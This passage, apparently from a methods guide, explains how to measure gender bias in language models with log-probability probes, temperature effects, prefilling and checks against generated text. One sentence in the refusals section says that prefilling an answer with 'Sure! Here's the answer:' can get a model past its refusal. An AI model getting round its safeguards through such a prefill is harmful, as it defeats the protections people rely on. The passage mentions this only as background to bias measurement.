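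| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 37% | 38% |

If all 50 descriptions had the same raw share of 72%, GPT-4o mini would have answered "female" 99% of the time at T = 0.2. It answered "female" 70% of the time, so the descriptions must have differed widely. The results by medical specialty at T = 0.5 confirm this. All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. Because many descriptions are near 0% or 100%, and shifts in the others partly cancel out, the average should stay nearly constant as temperature changes.

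The raw probabilities may have been less extreme than the specialty figures. The 50 descriptions covered 44 specialties, so "100%" often means all ten answers to a single description. A raw female share of 90% becomes 99% at T = 0.5, and ten draws would then all be female 88% of the time. The specialty results at T = 1 would be a better guide to the models' own probabilities.

Tsintsiper and colleagues also report a significant interaction between model and temperature, which would mean that temperature affected some models differently from others. Their test statistic is 364.8, with 11 degrees of freedom. Eleven degrees of freedom fits a comparison of all twelve combinations of model and temperature, which would include the large differences between models. Those differences alone produced a statistic of 363.6, so temperature seems to have added almost nothing.

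In a further test, the four models listed the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each case. The researchers measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap fell from 0.76 at T = 0.2 to 0.50 at T = 1. This fall could come from random variation alone, because a higher temperature makes lists for the same patient vary more from one batch to the next. The study has no comparison between batches for patients of the same sex, so we can't tell whether the patient's sex also mattered more at the higher temperature.

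Kumar and colleagues ran their main experiment at T = 0.5 and repeated it at 0.3 and 0.7 with one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The pronoun shares shifted modestly, and without a preceding sentence, the correlation between the model's choices and human gender stereotypes weakened as the temperature rose. The 1/T rule can't produce this weakening by itself, because it keeps the sentences in the same order from most male to most female, and the correlation depends only on that order. Sampling noise may have contributed, since a higher temperature brings the shares closer to 50%, where small errors more easily change their order. The researchers also combined answers from prompts that listed the feminine pronoun first and prompts that listed it second, and temperature can change the order of such averages. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

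### Experiments with stories and other longer texts

Early research on sampling settings and bias mostly concerned the tone of a text, not the gender of its characters. In *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, Das and Balke (2022) had six models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue sentences about Black and white people. They generated 150 continuations per prompt at each setting, with temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9. Toxic language and negative sentiment generally became less common as the temperature rose. They attributed this to neutral words gaining probability at the expense of offensive ones. They scored each group separately, so a falling score doesn't show that the gap between the groups narrowed. Because the prompts varied race, the result can't be carried over to the choice between "she" and "he".

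Che and colleagues state that the sampling step can change who appears in an ordinary model's text only through temperature and truncation. For the choice of these settings, they cite another 2022 study, by Dhamala and colleagues.

Temperature may also affect how a model writes about women once they appear. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) showed 60 computer-generated faces to GPT-4o mini and asked for 50-word stories about the people in them. Lee collected 3,000 stories at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2 and measured how similar the stories were. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at every temperature. The gap grew until T = 1.5 and shrank abruptly at T = 2. The 1/T rule does not cover similarity between stories, so it explains neither why the gap persisted nor why it changed.

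Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, did count characters. They asked six models to complete a very short story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. The prompts combined seven animals with four places, and each model wrote 50 stories per prompt at each of two or three temperatures (0.75, 1 and 1.25 for most models), for a total of 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and it agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 200 stories.

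Across all the stories, 40.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.2% feminine. For the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Finkley and colleagues report that these proportions did not vary by significant margins with temperature.

Saturation explains part of this result. Birds were neutral in 96.3% of stories, only 8 of 3,400 bears were feminine, and Mistral Medium wrote 9 feminine animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. The range of temperatures was also narrow. If every prompt had a feminine share of 2.2% at T = 1 and a single draw determined the gender, the share would rise only from 0.6% at T = 0.75 to 4.6% at T = 1.25.

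Other figures are harder to reconcile with the null result. GPT-5.1 made dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice masculine in more than 77% of stories. Under the same assumption, a share of 77% at T = 1 would rise to 83% at T = 0.75 and fall to 72% at T = 1.25, and a thousand stories per temperature should be enough to detect that difference. The share for cats would move in the opposite direction, but cats are only one of the seven animals. Possible explanations are that the four places had very different shares, that the words before the pronoun offset the change, or that GPT-5.1 ignored the temperature setting, as some other commercial models do. Without each prompt's share at each temperature, the null result remains partly unexplained.

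Che and colleagues measured a small change in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote stories about people in 60 occupations:

| Setting | Female protagonists |
|---|---|
| T = 1 | 78.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 79.3% |
| T = 0.5, top-p = 0.9 | 80.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 81.7% |

If every prompt had a raw female share of 78.6% and the choice depended on one draw, greedy decoding would have made every protagonist a woman. The share rose by only three points under greedy decoding, so nearly a fifth of the prompts must have led to a man. Saturation would produce an average this stable, with most occupations almost always female and a few almost always male. The four averages would fit equally well if less extreme occupations shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out.

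### Diffusion language models

Che and colleagues compared Qwen with diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks. One of these models, LLaDA, has a default sampler that often discards the less probable pronoun after drawing it. The researchers compared this sampler with one that chooses which blanks to fill without considering the words drawn for them.

They first ran LLaDA once on an empty row of blanks and read the female share at the position most likely to hold a gendered pronoun. They call this share the model's belief. Then they generated 20 stories for each of 180 prompts and compared the log-odds of a female protagonist with the log-odds of the belief. A slope of 1 means the stories follow the model's own probabilities. At a slope of 2, the log-odds in the stories change twice as fast from prompt to prompt as those in the belief, as the 1/T rule predicts at T = 0.5.

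| Temperature | 1/T | Slope, alternative sampler | Slope, default sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

Under the alternative sampler, the slope falls roughly as 1/T but is below 1/T at every temperature. Part of the shortfall arises because the sampler fills two blanks per step, so neither choice depends on the other. When the researchers filled one blank at a time at T = 1, the slope was 1.01.

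Under the default sampler, the slope barely falls until the temperature exceeds 1. A higher temperature makes the program draw improbable words more often, but the default sampler keeps rejecting them. As T rose from 0.3 to 1.3, the share of kept words that were not the most probable choice for their position grew from 10% to 90% under the alternative sampler, but only from 5% to 38% under the default. A user who raised the temperature to weaken the stereotypes would therefore see little change. Temperature has more effect under the alternative sampler, but that sampler spoils the text. At T = 1, its stories scored 1.72 out of 5 for fluency, and 87% of them contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

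The order in which the program fills the blanks has a separate effect on gender. In stories about a manager, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to the manager being female, but the default sampler produced a female manager in only 21% of stories. Exaggerating the 66% preference would have raised the share of female managers, so other words in the story must have changed the odds before the pronoun appeared.

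Che and colleagues tested this by stopping LLaDA just before it wrote the first gendered word. Up to that point, it had filled the most confident positions first in some stories and random positions in others. They then had it fill the remaining positions of every story in random order. On prompts where the model's probabilities for the two genders were close to even, 69% of the protagonists were men in the stories started with the most confident positions, compared with 49% in those started at random. The partial stories contained no gendered words, so the difference came from ordinary words that the model associates with men.

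This effect shrank as temperature rose. Compared with random order, confident-first order lowered the log-odds of a female protagonist by 0.73 at T = 0.3, 0.47 at T = 0.7 and 0.19 at T = 1. At T = 1.3 the difference was close to zero. A reduction of 0.73 would turn an even split into a female share of about 33%. These results are direct evidence that temperature can alter a character's gender through the words written before the pronoun, at least in this kind of model.

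The order can matter at low temperatures even if the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In an example from Che and colleagues, each of two blanks can hold a 1 or a 0. The pair 1-1 has probability 0.35, 1-0 has 0.25, 0-0 has 0.40, and 0-1 is impossible. Greedy decoding from the left picks 1 (total probability 0.60 in that position) and then 1 again. Greedy decoding from the right picks 0 (total probability 0.65 in that position) and then 0 again. Starting from the left misses 0-0, the most probable pair, just as greedy decoding missed "Tom". At T = 1, both orders produce each pair with its correct probability.

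The researchers' remedy, Fork-First Sampling, chooses the pronoun before the model writes anything else. It reads the belief, draws "she", "he" or "they" with those probabilities, and places the word in the empty row. The usual sampler then fills in the rest of the story around it. Because the pronoun is drawn from the raw probabilities, temperature affects only the remaining words. The slope stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. In the standard test at T = 0.5, at least 98% of protagonists kept the gender of the chosen pronoun.

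## Checking the probe against what the model writes

A researcher can read a log-probability correctly and still mispredict what the model writes. The model may open its answer with some other word, refuse to answer, or reason at length before it mentions anyone's gender. The probe may also use text that the model would rarely write. Generating text for some of the prompts and comparing it with the probe reveals these problems.

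### Answers that begin with another word

A probe of a chat model usually reads the first token of the answer. Suppose a researcher asks an invented model whether the surgeon in a short story is a man or a woman, and finds these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.93 | "surgeon is a", then "woman" (0.60), "man" (0.35) or another word (0.05) |
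| I | 0.05 | "can't tell from the story" |
| Man | 0.012 | none |
| Woman | 0.004 | none |
| all others | 0.004 | various |

The log-odds of "Woman" against "Man" are -1.10, which gives a female share of 25%. But most answers begin with "The", and the female share across all gendered answers is 62%. The 25% is correct for one-word answers, which make up less than 2% of what the model writes. The warning sign is that the two words together have a probability of only 0.016.

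*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues and compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, and less often for larger versions of the model. Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Adding a sample answer, "C", to the prompt increased the mismatch for five of the six models. With that sample, "C" was the most probable letter for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, although its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

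Those models are now old, but the problem outlived them. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested later models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They checked whether the most probable first token was an option letter at all. Then they prefilled the answer with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and checked again:

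| Model | Letter comes first, no prefill | Letter comes first, prefill | Accuracy among letters, no prefill | Accuracy among letters, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The accuracy columns compare only the option letters and ignore all other tokens. Without the prefill, Llama 3.1 8B rarely put a letter first, yet the most probable letter was still right 63% of the time. So low probability on the chosen words doesn't always make the comparison between them unreliable, but it can. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with the prefill. A gender probe has no correct answers to show which case applies, so a researcher who finds little probability on the gendered words has to read the text the model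 writes.

A gendered first token can mislead too. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that "A" may begin "A possible answer could be C". Similarly, "Woman" may begin "Woman or man, the story doesn't say". Reading a few dozen complete answers is usually enough to tell whether a model does this.

### Three remedies

Prefilling is the easiest remedy where the software allows it. In the surgeon example, prefilling "The surgeon is a" puts 0.95 of the probability on "woman" and "man" and gives a female share of 63%, close to the 62% over all answers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) used a similar prompt for 470 first names. The prompt asked whether the person was male or female and supplied the answer up to "is", and the paper then compared the logits of "male" and "female". The resulting female share for each name closely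 followed the share in US records, with a correlation of 0.87 in one comparison.

Instructions in the prompt work less well than prefilling. When Cappelletti and colleagues told models to answer only with one of the options, accuracy on one set of school science questions fell in six of eight models. But even with prefilling, a letter was the most probable token for only 41.2% of Phi-4's MMLU answers.

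The prefill can also change the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studied the openings of answers to maths problems. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave its most probable first token a mean probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most probable 0.000013. Forcing the model to begin with the twentieth barely reduced the proportion of correct solutions, from 87.7% to 85.4%. But solutions that began with different tokens differed in meaning, even when the researchers excluded the first token from the comparison. Different openings to a maths solution can converge because the problem has one right answer, but a question about a character's gender has none. A prefilled probe therefore measures only answers that begin with the prefill.

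Kim and No also found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B concentrated its probability on one opening token far more than the base version did. A researcher can therefore sample some answers first, use the most common openings as prefills, and weight the results by how often each opening occurs. In the surgeon example, a single prefill would cover 93% of answers.

Another remedy is to score complete answers, such as "The surgeon is a woman" and "The surgeon is a man". This works even if the gendered word comes late in the answer. But a model can give the same answer in many wordings, and any list of wordings will miss some. Longer answers also have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for length, but the result no longer gives the odds of the model writing one answer rather than another. Complete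 answers are easiest to compare when they differ in a single word and have the same number of tokens.

Reading the generated text is the most direct remedy and the only one that captures every wording. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that written answers can also be more stable than first tokens when the options in MMLU questions are reordered. It measured how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means that the answer never changed. For Gemma 7B, whose first tokens and written answers disagreed 56.8% of the time, the variation was 0.87 for first tokens and 0.56 for written answers. For a version of Mistral 7B with only 10.2% disagreement, both figures were 0.52. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the paper also tested its third token, which was slightly more stable than the first but less stable than the written answers.

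Written answers have their own drawback, because a person or a program has to classify them. In the earlier study, searching the text for option letters classified only 55% of the survey answers correctly, while a small language model trained on about a thousand labelled answers reached 99%.

### Refusals

When a model refuses to answer, the probe and the text may both be accurate, because the probe measures how the model ranks the options and the text shows what a user would receive. Llama 2 7B Chat refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions that Wang, Ma and colleagues asked. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so a user would have received no answers, although the researchers could still rank the option letters by their first-token probabilities.

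The leaning behind a refusal can still matter, because a different prompt, or a later version of the model with weaker safeguards, could expose it to ordinary users. Prefilling itself began as a way to attack models, since starting the answer with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" can get a model past its refusal. But a score computed from the few percent of probability left on "man" and "woman" shouldn't be the only description of a model that nearly always declines.

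Results are clearest when the proportion of refusals is reported alongside the proportions of female, male and neutral answers. If a model refuses 90% of the time, names a woman 7% of the time and names a man 3% of the time, women make up 70% of the answers that name a gender, but a reader who sees only that figure will think the model often names women. Prefilling hides all refusals, so a researcher who prefills has to measure them in a separate run without the prefill.

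### Text the model would rarely write

Many gender tests use sentences that the researchers wrote, with a blank for the pronoun. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether results on such sentences predict what models generate. They studied misgendering, which means using the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronoun the text has already given. They tested "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

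The researchers took three existing datasets and converted each so that they could run both kinds of test on it:

- MISGENDERED states a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank, as in "Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The researchers cut the text before the blank and let the model continue. In a second version they filled the blank correctly and let the model continue from the end.
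- RUFF also has blanks, but it names people by occupation and reveals the pronoun only by using it in an earlier sentence. The researchers converted it in the same two ways.
- TANGO was designed for generated text. It introduces a person with a pronoun and lets the model write on. The researchers took what the model wrote, turned its first pronoun into a blank, and compared the possible pronouns there.

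The comparison used six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The Llama models had 8 to 70 billion parameters. In the probability test, the model's choice was the pronoun that made the whole text most probable per token. In the generation test, the models wrote five continuations for each item, and the choice was the first pronoun in 50 generated tokens.

The two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". The agreement differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the range of correlations across models and pronouns, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For the first two datasets, the text was cut before the blank:

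| Dataset | Items per pronoun | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | 750 | -0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | 1,800 | -0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | 480 | 0.40 to 0.76 |

The near-zero correlations on MISGENDERED look worse than the 20.2% disagreement rate because results within each test varied little. If a model chose the correct pronoun 90% of the time in each of two unrelated tests, the tests would agree on 82% of items and still have a correlation of zero. Mixtral 8x22B chose correctly on every "xe" item in the probability test, so its correlation on those items is undefined.

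Part of the conflict would remain even if the probabilities were perfect. Subramonian and colleagues calculated the correlations from one continuation per item, and one continuation is a random draw. Their appendix gives the smallest possible chance of disagreement when the next word is a pronoun:

minimum disagreement = 1 - P(most probable pronoun) / P(all the pronouns together)

If the model assigns the correct pronoun 80% of the total probability for pronouns, the probability test counts the item as correct, but one continuation in five will contain a wrong pronoun. That is the rate the probabilities predict, so comparing the predicted 80% with the share of correct pronouns across many continuations would show no conflict.

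The words after the blank are another problem because the probability test, like any comparison of whole sentences, also counts how well those words fit each pronoun. When a model writes the sentence itself, it draws the pronoun before those words, so their fit has no effect on the choice. Even if the rest of the sentence has a probability of about one in a billion after either pronoun, the relative difference between the two probabilities can still decide the test's result.

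This explains why TANGO did better. Its blanks were in text the model had written, so the surrounding words were ones the model was likely to produce. The higher correlations may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the model had written any words after the blank to fit the pronoun it had sampled. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the two tests aren't independent.

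The study concerns pronouns that the text has already specified, so its figures don't apply directly to a model's default leaning between "she" and "he", but its lesson about sentences is still relevant. A probe that stops just before the gendered word can't be affected by the words after it, and building the probe from the model's own text avoids unnatural wording before that word.

### What human readers found

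Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations of MISGENDERED and RUFF items. On a sample of 200 that both labelled, they agreed on the pronouns 96% of the time. The automatic rule often did worse than this.

The automatic rule looked only at the first pronoun, so it missed errors later in the text. It also flagged pronouns that referred to other people or to things, such as "them" in a sentence about writing things down. It counted a text with no pronoun as correct, so it didn't distinguish avoiding a pronoun from using the right one. OLMo 2 13B often repeated the person's name instead of using a pronoun, and Llama 3.1 70B did so especially for people who use "xe".

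The readers also noticed gendered words that a list of pronouns misses. After being told that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl. When a pronoun count disagrees with the probe, the error may therefore be in the count.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used names instead of pronouns for similar reasons. They asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations and told the models to give the main character's full name. Pronouns could have referred to other characters, and first-person stories might have had no gendered pronouns for the main character. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and matched human labels for 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories. Names identify the main character, but inferring gender from them works less well when they are gender-neutral.

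### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning may already specify a woman or a man, in which case the probability of "she" in the answer will be close to 1 or 0. That probability applies only to that chain of reasoning, and another chain from the same prompt could lead to the opposite result.

As with the openings of stories, the model's overall leaning is an average over the chains it might write, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can list all the possible chains, so a researcher has to sample them:

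1. Generate many chains from the same prompt at T = 1 without truncation.
2. After each chain, add the start of the answer if the model needs it, and read the probabilities of the female and male words.
3. Average the female words' probability over the chains, and do the same for the male words.
4. Calculate the female share from the two averages.

Suppose a model writes 100 reasoning chains about an invented character and assigns the same total probability to gendered words after each one. In 60 chains the model decides the character is a woman, and the female share of that probability is then 98%. In 30 it decides the character is a man, and the share is 3%. In the other 10 it leaves the gender open, and the share is 40%. The average share is 64%, which is far from the share in any single chain.

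Averaging the log-odds would be a mistake here, because a chain that ends at 98% has much higher log-odds than one that ends at 90%, although the difference hardly changes what the model writes. The average would be 1.25, which corresponds to a female share of 78%.

Reading probabilities after each chain saves little work compared with counting sampled answers, although log-probabilities have a large advantage over sampling for a fixed prompt. In this example, the standard error of the 64% is 4.3 percentage points with probabilities and 4.8 with sampled answers, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which chains were sampled. A matched control also needs its own chains, because reasoning about the test prompt would mention the detail that the control leaves out.

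*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that skipping the reasoning and reading the first word of an immediate answer can misrepresent how a model behaves in normal use. It compared standard and reasoning versions of models on a measure of implicit bias covering several kinds of stereotype. Reasoning lowered the average score by 0.189. The reduction was 0.408 for Claude models but only 0.001 for Llama models, and the differences for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

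In that study, measuring immediate answers would overstate the bias in reasoned answers for the Claude and GPT models, but would make almost no difference for Llama. The averages combine gender with other stereotypes, including racial ones, and the effect varied between topics, so they can't be used to correct a gender probe. Each model needs to be tested with and without reasoning on the prompts under study.

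### Do probes predict realistic use?

The most serious criticism of next-word probes is that they may measure something that doesn't matter to users. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared short tests of gender and occupation with three longer tasks: bedtime stories for children, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests did not correlate significantly with results on the longer tasks. The model with the least bias on a short test was no more likely than chance to have the least bias in longer texts.

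The study's first version, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), describes the comparison in detail. It covered 40 occupations and seven chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's PaLM family. It used three measures:

- Skew is the average difference between the male and the female share.
- Neutrality is the average size of that difference, whichever way it points.
- Stereotype is the average difference between results that match an occupation's stereotype and results that go against it.

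For the longer tasks, the researchers generated 30 texts per occupation with each Llama model and 64 with each PaLM model, and classified each text by whether most of its pronouns were male or female. Llama 2 13B had the least bias of the three Llama models on every short test. On the longer tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a model at random.

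This is strong evidence against choosing a model for bedtime stories based on one short test. It's weaker evidence against log-probabilities, because the short and long tests differed in much more than how the researchers measured the result. The prompts were different, and the short stereotype test gave models a different task, working out whom a pronoun referred to. The longer tasks also agreed poorly with each other, with results from generated bedtime stories a bad guide to results from generated reading exercises, although neither used log-probabilities. The problem is largely that results from one kind of prompt don't carry over well to another.

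The results of the short tests may also have been less certain than they looked. The first version treats them as free of statistical error because the prompts were fixed, but different wordings could have changed which of three similar models ranked first. With so few models, even a moderate relationship would also be hard to detect.

A probe can misjudge a model's overall gender balance and still correctly predict how that balance differs between prompts. The ten models that Chen, Zhan and colleagues tested made most of their main characters women, typically between 65% and just over 80%. GPT-2 XL, an older model without the same further training, wrote men in 82% of its stories. Although the ten models favored women overall, they ranked occupations by their share of female characters much as human stereotypes do. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship,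 their agreement with human ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Each model's order was closer to those ratings than to US employment figures. A probe that captured this order would predict which jobs get more female characters, even if it missed the overall excess of women.

Defenders of probes argue that generated text can also fail to reveal a model's gender preference. A refusal hides any preference the model has, and a small sample can miss rare outcomes. A probe can distinguish a 1% chance of a female mechanic from a 0.01% chance, which matters in a product that writes millions of stories.

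They also point out that the shortcut of asking a model about its own preferences is worse. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities that models give to text with the models' answers to questions about language. According to Subramonian and colleagues' summary, the answers did not consistently indicate what the models could do. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that Hu and Levy advised against replacing probabilities with questions where a task translates easily into probabilities. This advice applies to asking "Would you write 'she' or 'he' for an engineer?", since a researcher can instead read the probabilities of "she" and "he" after a sentence about an engineer.

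This defence justifies preferring a probe to a model's description of itself, but it doesn't answer Lum and colleagues, who compared short tests with what models wrote. Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to the final use, which means testing generated text for a chatbot and probabilities for software that ranks existing texts by probability. For a chatbot, the probe is therefore a supplement to testing generated text. It can screen thousands of prompts with little compute and isolate the effect of a single word, but only text generated from realistic prompts can support a claim about what users will see.

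### Running the check

The following check compares a probe with the model's own text on a subset of prompts:

1. Sort the prompts by their log-odds, divide them into ten equal groups and draw two at random from each. This covers strong and weak leanings in both directions.
2. Generate text from each of the 20 prompts at T = 1, with top-k, top-p, penalties and word bans switched off. Keep the system prompt, the chat markers and any prefill the same as in the probe.
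3. Count how often the first token belongs to the female or the male set, and compare the counts with the probe.
4. Let the texts run long enough to identify the person's gender. Label each one as female, male, neutral, unclear or a refusal.
5. Have two people label a sample independently, and compare their labels with the automatic ones.
6. Compare the female share in the complete texts with the probe, prompt by prompt.

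Step 3 checks the probe and the sampling setup for errors. At T = 1 without truncation, the first-token frequencies must approach the probe's probabilities as the number of samples grows. If the probe gives a female share of 25%, then 400 gendered first tokens should include about 100 female ones, and 95% of such sets of 400 will have between 83 and 117. A count far outside that range points to an error, such as a missed spelling of "She", a missing chat marker, or a different temperature that the software applied by default.

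One prompt in twenty will fall outside its range by chance, so it's better to test all the prompts together. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the predicted share from the counted share, divides by the standard error and squares the result. If the probe is right, the sum of these squares for 20 prompts should be about 20, and it will exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time.

Step 6 tests whether the probe is useful for longer texts. Here is an invented result for four of the prompts:

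| Job | Probe | First tokens | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| Teacher | 60% | 58% | 82% |
| Engineer | 25% | 27% | 58% |
| Mechanic | 10% | 9% | 31% |

The first tokens match the probe, so the log-probabilities are correct. The stories contain many more women than the probe predicts, but the jobs stay in the same order, and the log-odds for each job rise by a similar amount, between 1.1 and 1.4. The researcher can use this probe to compare jobs but has to measure the overall share of women from the stories.

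A low correlation in step 6 doesn't necessarily count against the probe, because random variation in the counts lowers it. Suppose the true female shares average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts. Even a perfect probe would then reach only these correlations with the counted shares:

| Texts per prompt | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
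| 30 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

A researcher can reduce this noise without generating more text by cutting each text just before its first gendered word and reading the female and male probabilities at that point. The female share of their total then replaces the count of the word the model drew. If the model sampled at T = 1 without truncation, the average of these shares estimates the same quantity as the count, but it varies less because it removes the randomness of drawing the gendered word. The method is suitable only where the first gendered word refers to the right person.

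The pattern of disagreement usually suggests what to do next:

| Result of the check | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens differ from the probe | wrong tokens, chat markers or sampling settings | correct the set-up and start again |
| First tokens match, but few are gendered | other openings, refusals or reasoning | prefill a common opening, or label complete answers |
| Stories keep the order but not the level | earlier words push most prompts the same way | compare prompts with the probe, and take the level from the stories |
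| Stories keep neither | the probe's prompt doesn't represent the task | measure the task's own texts |

The result applies only to the model, prompts and kind of text used in the check. A probe that predicts gender well in bedtime stories needs a new check before anyone uses it for job references or on an updated version of the model.
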